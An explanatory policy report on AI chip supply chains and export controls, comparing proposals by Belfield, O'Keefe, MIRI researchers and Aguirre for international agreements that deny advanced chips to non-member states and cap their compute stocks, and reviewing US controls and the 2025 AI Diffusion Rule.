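# Withholding advanced AI chips from states outside an AI agreement, and capping the stocks they can build up

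## What are AI chips, and why can a few countries decide who gets them?

AI chips are processors built mainly to train or run artificial intelligence models. A few companies in a few countries supply nearly all of the advanced ones. Several proposals for an international agreement on AI would make use of this concentration. States that joined and kept the rules (members) could keep buying the most advanced chips but would refuse to sell them to any other state (a non-member). A non-member would then struggle to build up the computing power, or compute, that the largest AI systems need. Whether such a refusal could hold depends first on what the chips do and who controls the steps in making them.

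### What the chips do and how to count them

An AI chip performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, and modern AI models consist mostly of this arithmetic. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. Nvidia's chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developed from chips for drawing images on a screen. Google designed the TPU more narrowly, for the operations that AI models use.

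Developers use the chips for training and inference. Training a model means running large amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjusting its billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. A large training run uses thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. A state with few chips cannot train a very large model in a reasonable time, and even if it obtains a finished model from elsewhere, it can serve only a limited number of users.

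The unit for this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP per second describes the speed of a chip, and total FLOP describes the size of a training run. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format now common in AI. Chips in a real data centre run below their peak. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, assume half of it when they estimate training costs. On that assumption each H100 delivers 10^15 FLOP per second, a day has 86,400 seconds, and 10,000 of the chips running for 23 days perform

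10,000 × 10^15 × 86,400 × 23 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives about the same figure for the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A thousand chips would reach that total in about 230 days, so a developer short of chips can compensate by training for longer. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which the 10,000 chips would pass in 28 hours.

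Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents: they divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of the seventh-generation TPU, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on paper specifications and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

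A state's compute stock is all the working AI chips that it or its companies hold at one time. The chips they buy each year add to that stock. Refusing to sell to a non-member limits only new purchases, so it keeps the chips it already owns.

### How a chip comes into being, and in whose hands

Making an AI chip starts with design, in which engineers set the chip's requirements, work out its circuits and use specialised software to turn them into a physical blueprint. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer at firms with tens of thousands of employees, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The leading designers are the American firms Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and China's Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. Huawei, which manufactures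 through a separate supply chain, accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025.

Most of these companies own no factory. They send the blueprint to a fabrication plant, or fab, which prints it onto a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, develops the coating so that gaps open in it, and etches away the material under the gaps. Hundreds of such steps build up the transistors and then the wiring that connects them. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines, which weigh 165 tons each.

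The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly every leading AI chip, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Matching TSMC takes more than buying EUV machines, since the American chipmaker Intel has them too. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) named Intel and South Korea's Samsung as TSMC's only major competitors and put TSMC's share of advanced AI chips at 90%. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

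The processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips with electrical connections running vertically through the silicon. Three companies make most of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI judged it perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025.

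Packaging connects the processor to its memory. For the H100, TSMC places the processor and six stacks of memory side by side on a slice of silicon that carries the dense wiring between them. TSMC therefore controls both fabrication and packaging, and a buyer who found another fab to make the processor would still need a company that could package it.

In the last step, assemblers mount the packaged chips on circuit boards and install the boards in servers for data centres. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this, often in third countries. *Much more than microchips* (Horwich 2026) identifies Mexico as a major source of American imports of AI-related goods. Server assembly is a weaker point of control than the earlier steps because more companies can do it. It also separates the seller from the user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that a chip designer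 often delivers its chips to an assembler rather than to the company that will run them.

Output at these steps cannot rise quickly. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing, since new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. During a shortage, selling chips to one customer makes others wait. IFP, also a Washington think tank, estimated this effect for Nvidia's H200, an older chip that uses the same memory stacks as the newer B200. If the supply of that memory were fixed, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay roughly 75,000 B200s. While the shortage lasts, a government that blocks a foreign sale costs its own companies less revenue than it would if chips were plentiful, because other customers will buy them.

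### Who holds the world's AI compute

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), put world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. In May 2026, Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put it at around 20 million. Both numbers are now too low. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google with its TPUs, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. All such totals are approximate because companies do not consistently disclose their sales. Epoch AI infers sales from financial reports, analysts' figures and press coverage, and for most chips the top of its 90% confidence interval is about twice the bottom.

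The United States has most of the world's AI chips. According to customs records and production data summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up there, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18% in all other countries combined. An earlier Epoch AI count, based on known clusters of chips in May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. The two counts used methods too different to show whether China's share fell. China's share is also uncertain because smuggled chips may make up about a third of its compute.

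A chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a company from a third. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but American companies also build data centres abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of AI models, rent most of the hardware they use from cloud companies. Chinese companies can also rent computing outside China. An agreement that limited a state's compute stock would have to specify whether it counted chips by location, owner or user, and the choice could change a country's total considerably.

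### How a government refuses a sale

An export control is a law that requires a licence to sell listed goods abroad and lets the government refuse it. In the United States, the Commerce Department keeps the list. AI chips fall under entry 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090, as Compute Law Blog sets out. Chips are listed according to their "total processing performance", which is their speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers they work on. The rule of October 2023 set the main threshold at 4,800, and an H100 scores about 2,000 × 8, or 16,000. It also added a second test, performance divided by the area of the chip, to stop companies from wiring together many small chips that each stay under the limit.

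A seller must apply for a licence to export a chip on the list, and the government reviews some applications more strictly than others. For some destinations it applies a presumption of denial, refusing applications unless there is a special reason to grant them. For others it decides case by case. In January 2026 the Commerce Department opened case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* reports that applicants for an H200 licence must show that the exports will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. A government can therefore make the same licence requirement almost a ban or almost a formality without changing the list.

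Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and many reach their buyers without entering the United States, but American law still applies to them in two ways. First, a foreign-made product needs an American licence if controlled American parts, software or technology make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. Second, the foreign direct product rule covers certain goods even if they contain no American parts, provided that the manufacturer made them using American technology or software, or factory equipment derived from American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory relies on American design software and machines, so the rule could also cover a chip that a non-member designed for itself and ordered from TSMC.

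A foreign company has a strong reason to comply, since the American government can cut it off from the tools and software it depends on. But the controls work better when the company's own government agrees to them. The Dutch government, for example, decides on licences for ASML's machines. Belfield stresses that the American controls on China rely on the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. The United States and several allies also control exports of chipmaking machines, high-bandwidth memory and unpackaged processors. Without these controls, a country that could not buy finished chips could buy the machines and parts to make them.

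### A comparison with nuclear supply

Governments have long tried to keep nuclear technology, which also has civilian and military uses, out of certain hands. The 48 countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group apply common guidelines to their nuclear exports, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a leaflet from the American nuclear regulator, the NRC. Belfield compares the group's task with that of controlling chips. Each of the dual-use goods on the group's list, meaning industrial goods that could also serve a weapons programme, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three. The companies at those steps are mainly in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Withholding chips would therefore need the active consent of about five governments, whereas withholding nuclear goods needs that of dozens.

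Belfield credits the nuclear range to a 2019 work by Doyle that is missing from the paper's reference list, so it is hard to check. Five is also a slight undercount, since O'Keefe adds Germany and the United Kingdom as holders of key inputs or intellectual property. The number of makers does not by itself show how hard it would be for a newcomer to join them. Belfield's stronger argument for that difficulty is that several of these companies have earned monopoly profits for years. This gave rivals a strong incentive to break in, but they have mostly failed because the supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. A newcomer would also have to master every step, as China is trying to do, so the hardest step would determine how quickly it could catch up.

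Some members could undermine the agreement more than others by selling to a non-member. A buyer of Dutch EUV machines would still lack TSMC's skill in using them, whereas Taiwan could supply finished processors. But TSMC needs Dutch machines, American software and Korean memory to keep producing, so the other members could respond to Taiwanese sales by withholding those.

AI chips are a harder case than nuclear material in one respect. O'Keefe, who favours a chip agreement modelled loosely on nuclear controls, concedes that the chips have far more harmless and beneficial uses than highly enriched uranium. Belfield and co-authors estimated in 2024 that state-of-the-art AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, but a state that loses access to them loses computing for its hospitals, universities and software companies as well as for any laboratory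 that might train a dangerous model. This gives a non-member more reason to join the agreement, and also a fairer complaint against the states that shut it out.

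## What would an agreement deny to states that stay outside?

How much a non-member would lose depends on the terms of the agreement. In four designs by researchers, members accept rules for their own AI development and refuse to sell advanced AI chips to non-members. The designs differ on what members may still do with their chips, whether a non-member could buy a few chips or rent some, and whether China would be a member.

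### Chips in return for safeguards

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would export state-of-the-art AI chips only to states that comply with safeguards on training the largest AI models. Safeguards are agreed rules, with inspection, that show whether a facility serves only permitted purposes. An International AI Agency would write them and monitor compliance. Belfield models this agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957 and sets nuclear safeguards. He models the agreement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, which bars its members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with the IAEA's safeguards.

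To comply, a state would have to regulate its own AI developers, and Belfield expects this regulation to grow in steps. Companies would have to assess the risks of a very large training run before starting it, protect the model against theft, open their biggest data centres to auditors, and share the results of safety tests. Most of these rules would apply only to projects above a training compute threshold, which Belfield takes to be usually 10^26 FLOP.

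Belfield proposes four phases. In the first, the United States and its allies would give every state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier and record its owner in a registry for as long as the chip exists. Reports from six companies would suffice at first: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. In phase two, each company that handled a chip would sign for it, creating a chain of custody. If the chip turned up with a forbidden buyer, the last company on record would be responsible, so every company would have a reason to check its customers. Inspectors would also audit suppliers and data centres at random to look for diversion, the transfer of legally sold chips to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them. Belfield argues that they could skip most chips, because a data centre for the largest models needs so many that a sample would probably expose diversion. Phase three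 would add features to the chips themselves, such as a way to confirm their location or switch them off remotely. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in phase four.

The first three phases would help to enforce existing American export controls even if no agreement followed, so governments could start on them without committing to phase four. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to police AI chips through the hardware itself, explains that export controls depend on someone being able to check what a buyer does with a chip after the sale, notice when chips pass through a third country, and stop a barred company from renting equivalent computing or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves don't provide these abilities. If members extended the ban to more countries without the earlier work, the same gaps would remain and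 more buyers would try to exploit them.

Belfield is less clear about how many chips a non-member could still buy. In his summary, states that failed to comply could not import advanced chips at all. In the detailed proposal, members restrict exports of "(large quantities of)" such chips, and a state outside the agency may not "accumulate a large quantity", but he gives no number for "large". A total ban would affect civilian users as well as AI laboratories. An accumulation cap, which limits the compute stock that a state may build up, could spare civilian users, but officials would have to know how many chips the country already held before they approved a sale. Members could compromise by selling non-members chips with restricted connections to other chips, a feature Belfield describes. These chips would run ordinary AI programs but could not work together in a cluster big enough to train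 a very large model.

Belfield's main worry is a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers by leaving them unregulated, much as a tax haven attracts money. Its developers would save the cost of audits and tests and could undercut competitors in member states. If they trained a dangerous model, it could still harm the members. He asks why the countries that make the chips would supply a state that weakened both their security and their companies. The argument is persuasive only if those countries impose costly rules themselves, because a government that regulates lightly loses little to a haven and its chipmakers gain a customer.

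Exclusion would last only while a state failed to comply. If it changed its practice, the members could reassess it and let it buy chips again. Belfield leaves that judgement to the members, with the agency helping to monitor, and he sets no deadline or test that would oblige them to lift the exclusion. A government considering expensive new regulation would want a firmer promise, since members might have commercial or political reasons to keep a competitor waiting.

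Belfield expects the agreement to cause resentment. Critics attack the NPT for dividing the world into states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. Big chip importers without strong AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could object to the agreement on the same ground. He responds to the charge that it would antagonise China by arguing that American controls already cut off all China's access to advanced chips, while the agreement would at least offer a way to regain it. This comparison is less accurate in 2026 than it was in 2024, because the United States now reviews H200 sales to China case by case. A Chinese company may therefore obtain some advanced chips without its government joining the agreement. To attract new members, the agreement would have to offer clearly better access than a non-member could get through ordinary licensing.

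### Regulation, shared benefits and exclusion

Many states have no developers of very large models and might see little point in paying to regulate them. In Chips for Peace, O'Keefe, a legal researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, proposes a payment to address this. The name recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which proposed spreading the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers.

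Members would commit to regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, within their borders and to sharing its benefits with states that would otherwise gain little. They would also commit to keeping non-members from undercutting these efforts, partly through export controls. Regulation and export controls cost members money, and the shared benefits compensate them. Without export controls, developers could avoid regulation by moving to a non-member state.

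O'Keefe would regulate only models that evaluators find to have dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. Other models would fall outside the agreement, and each government could regulate them as it liked. The benefits might be subsidised access to AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity for running them, or cash. O'Keefe wants the receiving states to say what they would find attractive, because some in the Global South feel that the IAEA's similar programmes have fallen short and because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. However, a state could collect chips or a copy of a model and then leave the agreement. Access to a model in another member's data centre would be safer to share, since the host could cut it off.

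O'Keefe proposes protecting models better against theft by non-members, controlling exports to them and, more speculatively, using hardware that blocks certain risky uses. He imagines the export controls as a modern version of CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their Cold War embargo on the Communist bloc. The controls could later extend from chips and chipmaking machines to large amounts of cloud computing and to the models themselves. The aim is to keep a non-member from building, buying, stealing or using a high-risk model, "except under conditions multilaterally set" by the members. A non-member might therefore get some chips on agreed terms, though O'Keefe does not say how many.

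Member states would negotiate the safety standards, and a central organisation would issue them. Each member would then write them into its own law. O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. Experts from the organisation would inspect members, members would review one another, and the most powerful members would also use their intelligence services and diplomacy. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to both chips and AI software.

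That threat would work better against some members than others. O'Keefe warns that governments may be lenient towards their national champions, or towards models they develop for their own use. The United States has the leading developers and therefore the most to be lenient about. But American companies also design most of the chips, so the other members could hardly keep an embargo going if they expelled it.

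### Export rules written as treaty clauses

The most detailed export rules are in a full draft agreement published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. The agreement has a more drastic purpose, because MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task) until developers can build it safely. A Coalition Technical Body would run the agreement from day to day, under an Executive Council that would at first consist only of the United States and China. Either country could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

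Article VI, which contains the export rules, begins with factories. Inspectors would track every new AI chip from the manufacture of its processor and memory, through packaging and assembly, until it reached a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Under Paragraph 4, no member could transfer an AI chip, or equipment for making one, unless the Technical Body authorised and tracked the transfer. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, though Article V requires two weeks' notice of each shipment. Sales of chips or equipment to buyers in non-member states would face a presumption of denial. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI paper, notes that shared export controls in effect require a licence from an international authority. Governments currently issue these licences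 themselves. The Netherlands, for instance, would need the Technical Body's consent before ASML sold a machine, and would have no veto.

A presumption of denial leaves room for exceptions, but the draft sets no criteria for granting them and guarantees non-members no minimum supply. Article I goes beyond trade and allows only members to own or operate chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members would therefore hold that a non-member should not have a large compute stock, even if it bought the chips years earlier.

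The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Even a sale between members would not be presumed acceptable. The whole Executive Council would have to consent, and it would consider how likely the buyer was to divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip is typically useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can make chips for many years. A state could join, build up a chip industry with other members' machines, and then withdraw.

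Under paragraphs 5 and 6, members could trade other advanced chips freely among themselves but could sell them to non-members only if the Technical Body authorised and tracked the sale. The draft counts as advanced any chip made with a 28-nanometre or newer process. That generation came into use around 2011, so the rule would cover the processors in practically all current phones and laptops. The draft sets no presumption for or against approving a sale and leaves unclear whether selling a finished phone counts as selling a chip. Belfield, by contrast, would restrict only state-of-the-art AI chips and the most advanced equipment for making them. Control over ordinary processors would give members far more power over a non-member, but members would also be blamed for shortages that had nothing to do with AI.

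Paragraph 7 allows the Executive Council to limit total annual production of AI chips to what members need for replacements and modest growth. The limit helps keep members from building up large stockpiles, which could let a member develop superintelligence sooner after leaving the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could end the production of new AI chips altogether if monitoring proved impossible or smuggling could not be prevented. Smugglers would then have no new chips to divert, but members would not get any either.

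A member that left would lose its future chip supply and much of what it already had. Article XV would require it to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, to surrender or permanently disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. A state that had never joined would have no such duty under the treaty, so a government unsure of its long-term intentions might find it safer to stay out. The duty would also be hard to enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is difficult to design shared export controls that still work if a member later decides to break them. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the NPT and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

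The draft has looser rules for remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network, usually by renting them from a cloud company. A non-member could still rent chips inside a member state, because inspectors there could check that nobody used them for a prohibited training run. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has an annotated version of the draft. According to the notes, members could go further and bar non-members from renting chips, or even from connecting to members' AI models.

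Without such a ban, one incentive to join would be much weaker. MIRI proposes rewarding states that join with access to the members' computing clusters, but an outsider that could rent the same chips would not need to join to use them. To preserve the incentive, members would have to reserve lower prices or guaranteed capacity for one another.

MIRI also proposes putting pressure on non-members through other kinds of trade. Members would ban imports of AI services from non-members, because companies there could save money by neglecting safety, and would restrict non-members' access to raw materials for AI hardware. They would also forbid their own citizens and companies to fund, teach or equip banned AI research anywhere. Poorer members would receive technical help and support with their costs.

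### How the designs compare

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025) outlines a fourth design more briefly, in which members of an international agreement would use export controls to restrict other states' access to high-end hardware. Members could also receive technical help in managing their AI systems. Aguirre, a physicist at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, wants hard caps of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one. The United States would first pause larger training runs at home and require chipmakers to build in controls so that large clusters would need regular permission to keep computing. It would then negotiate the agreement and an international agency with China and every other country that can manufacture advanced chips.

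Aguirre's training cap of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times MIRI's cap of 10^24. Running at half their peak speed, 100,000 H100s would need about 116 days to reach Aguirre's cap and less than three hours to reach MIRI's.

| | Belfield | O'Keefe | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is a member, and who decides? | States that follow the AI agency's safeguards; members decide, and the agency helps to monitor | States that adopt the common safety standards; inspectors and other members check | States that join; the United States and China rule on violations | States that sign; a new agency oversees them |
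| What AI chips could a non-member buy? | None, or no large quantity (no figure) | Perhaps some, on members' conditions (no figure) | Almost none: presumption of denial | Restricted access to high-end hardware (no figure) |
| Does the ban include chipmaking equipment? | Yes, the most advanced | Yes | Yes, and sales between members need the Executive Council's consent | Not specified |
| Could a non-member rent chips? | Yes, but cloud companies report large jobs | Members might restrict large amounts | Yes, under monitoring; members could ban it | Not specified |
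| What do members give up? | Training the largest models without risk assessments, audits and tests | Unregulated frontier AI; the biggest winners also share benefits | Training above 10^24 FLOP, large unmonitored clusters, some AI and chip research | Training above 10^27 FLOP and running AI above 10^20 FLOP per second |
| Is China a member? | Probably not | Open | Yes, with a veto | Yes, as a founder |

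No design specifies how many chips a non-member could hold. MIRI's figure of 16 H100-equivalents applies to members, which could keep clusters up to that size outside monitored facilities.

Smaller states could also object to the designs for different reasons. Belfield's and O'Keefe's rules would be the same for every member, unlike those of the NPT, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and prohibits all other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. But only a few members have developers able to train the largest models, so the rest would be adopting rules for an industry they do not have. O'Keefe's payments would give them something in return. MIRI's ban would restrict the leading countries most, because they do the most of what it would prohibit, but two of those countries would hold all the votes.

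### What changes if China is a member

If China stayed outside, it would be the largest non-member and could supply chips to the others. An agreement among American allies would not prevent Huawei from selling its AI chips to a country the members had shut out. If China joined, inspectors would monitor its factories, and its exports would face the same presumption of denial. MIRI argues that no country left outside could then realistically make state-of-the-art chips.

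The larger effect of China joining would be to remove the second chip supplier. The chips already in China would add little to the members' share of AI compute, because China has only about a tenth of the compute added since 2022, by Epoch AI's count.

China's position also determines how much the other members can safely give up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody restrained the rest, they expected the next developer to catch up in a couple of years. A ban on large training runs would therefore achieve little without China. Under Belfield's proposal, members would continue to train the largest models under supervision, so they would lose less if China stayed out. But he does not want democratic allies held back by safeguards that others ignore,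 which limits how demanding the safeguards could become without China.

Bringing China into the agreement would require the United States to reverse much of its present policy. Under the MIRI draft, Nvidia's newest chips could go to monitored data centres in China with a presumption of approval. The American government would keep a veto over chipmaking equipment, so it could still refuse China the most advanced Dutch machines. But China would have the same veto over everyone else's equipment, including machines for factories in the United States. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI.

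China too would give up a lot by joining. Article VIII would let the coalition control or ban research that advances the manufacture of AI chips, the field in which China is trying to catch up. The Chinese government would trade the prospect of making chips as good as foreign ones for a supply of foreign chips that it could lose if the agreement collapsed.

Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. He names three obstacles to Chinese membership: the general hostility between the two countries, Chinese objections to the export controls, and fear of Chinese espionage. Yet under phase four of his plan, states can buy chips in quantity only if they participate in the agency. If the agency did not admit China, China could not regain access to those chips by joining, and the agreement would simply continue the export controls against it. The offer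 of chips in return for participation would mean more to states such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips and could realistically join.

O'Keefe leaves China's membership open but gives a practical reason for admitting it. China is trying to build an independent chip industry, and if it succeeds, an agreement that excludes it will be much weaker. Members would do better to seek a deal before then, while China still needs foreign chips and they can offer it access in return for accepting inspection. Once China makes equally good chips, the members would have little to offer. But China has a reason to keep building its industry as long as it expects success to earn it better terms.

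Chinese membership is harder to arrange because TSMC is based in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory and would be unlikely to accept as an equal signatory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement could put TSMC's factories under inspection. Taiwan would then have to enforce export decisions over which China, but not Taiwan, had a veto. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be in much the same position unless the United States and China gave them seats on the Executive Council.

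## What have governments already tried?

No group of governments has yet agreed to withhold AI chips from states outside an AI agreement. The nearest precedents are American export controls, the controls that several allies added, and a January 2025 US rule that capped how much AI compute most countries could import. Each government acted under its own law and could change its policy alone, as the United States often has.

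### American controls on China since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports to China of advanced AI chips, and of the machines, parts and expert help that Chinese factories would need to make them. At first a chip needed a licence only if it was fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, which were versions of its best chips with slower links. In October 2023 the department replaced the link-speed test with its present performance thresholds, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell below them.

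Once a threshold was published, designers could make chips that stayed under it. A cap on a country's total compute would be less vulnerable to this, because slower chips would also use up part of the allowance. But if the cap counted only chips above a threshold, companies could still get around it with slower ones.

The 2023 rules also applied to countries other than China. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) explains that the US began to require licences for chip exports to countries such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, because officials worried that Chinese institutions were renting chips abroad or buying them through shell companies. The Emirati company G42 got access to Nvidia chips only after months of negotiation, during which it gave up its holdings in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei technology and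 partnered with Microsoft.

The G42 case is evidence that withholding chips can change an outsider's behaviour, but it involved one company, and the American demands were about China rather than AI safety. The United States never made China a similar offer, so China could not regain access by regulating its AI developers. Its reaction to the controls is therefore a poor guide to how a state would respond if it could get chips by joining an agreement.

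### How allies came to apply their own controls

Under American pressure, the Dutch government began keeping ASML's EUV machines out of China in 2019 by not granting the export licence. The American rules of 2022 also covered older types of equipment, but they left Dutch and Japanese companies free to sell many machines that their American competitors could no longer supply. The United States therefore pressed both governments to follow, and the three reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them in September for ASML's more advanced machines of the generation before EUV.

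Chinese factories used the interval to buy chipmaking machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, although ASML attributed much of the increase to older orders that it could only then fill. Members of an agreement could expect a similar rush if they announced a cap before all of them were ready to enforce it.

Later controls gave allies a more direct reason to cooperate. In December 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment made abroad, but exempted countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own control list in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies now need a permit to supply them.

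These governments coordinate their controls, but each can still relax its own. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that Japan and the Netherlands have many ways to delay cooperation and that Washington has few tools to compel them. If the United States also restricted chip sales to its allies, they might refuse further controls on equipment or undo existing ones, and Chinese chipmakers could catch up quickly. The allied controls show that the few governments holding the chokepoints can act together against one country for several years, but these governments could still buy all the chips they wanted and did not have to accept limits on their own AI developers.

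### A cap on national stocks

The closest precedent for an accumulation cap is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration released on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The framework required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country and sorted countries into three tiers.

The top tier was 18 allies that could buy without limit: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and their applications faced a presumption of denial. Every other country was in the middle tier and faced the cap.

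The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet for the rule, expresses the limits in chips. The rule itself, which the online archive AGORA reproduces in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), uses total processing performance (TPP), on which an H100 scores exactly 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The limit for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, and

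790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s,

which the White House rounded to 50,000. The other limits convert in the same way.

| Limit | TPP in the rule | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per calendar year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One middle-tier country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same country after an arrangement with Washington | up to 1,580 million | up to 99,800 |
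| One approved national company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 |

The rule set its limits in units of computing power, so a country that chose faster chips would have been allowed fewer of them. The policy was to presume approval of a country's applications up to its limit and to deny them beyond it. The limits were not permanent, because the government would review the allocations for later years annually.

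The limit could double if the country's government signed an arrangement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. This is the closest governments have come to offering chips in return for membership in an agreement. But the terms would have aligned the country with American policy, and the rule did not require it to regulate dangerous AI development. The rule also described no way to move from the middle tier to the top one, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, so a government that met every American demand could still expect no more than twice the ordinary allocation for its country.

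### What the cap left out

The rule would have limited the computing power each country bought over several years, although it called the allocation a "permitted cumulative installed base". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, would have added up the computing power it had licensed to each country since the start of 2025. Chips delivered earlier did not count. The rule had no provision for subtracting worn-out or broken chips, so the tally could only rise. Counting purchases this way is much easier than finding out what a country has.

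Three exemptions allowed a middle-tier country to have far more than 50,000 chips:

- Orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents per buyer each year needed no licence and did not count towards the national limit. The White House expected most orders, especially those from universities and hospitals, to fall in this category.
- A company from any country outside the bottom tier could apply to become a "national validated end user". Its own limit rose every quarter and did not count towards the country's.
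- Cloud companies based in the top tier, such as Microsoft, could become "universal" validated end users and build data centres in most of the world without further licences. They could place up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and 25% in all countries outside the top tier together. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

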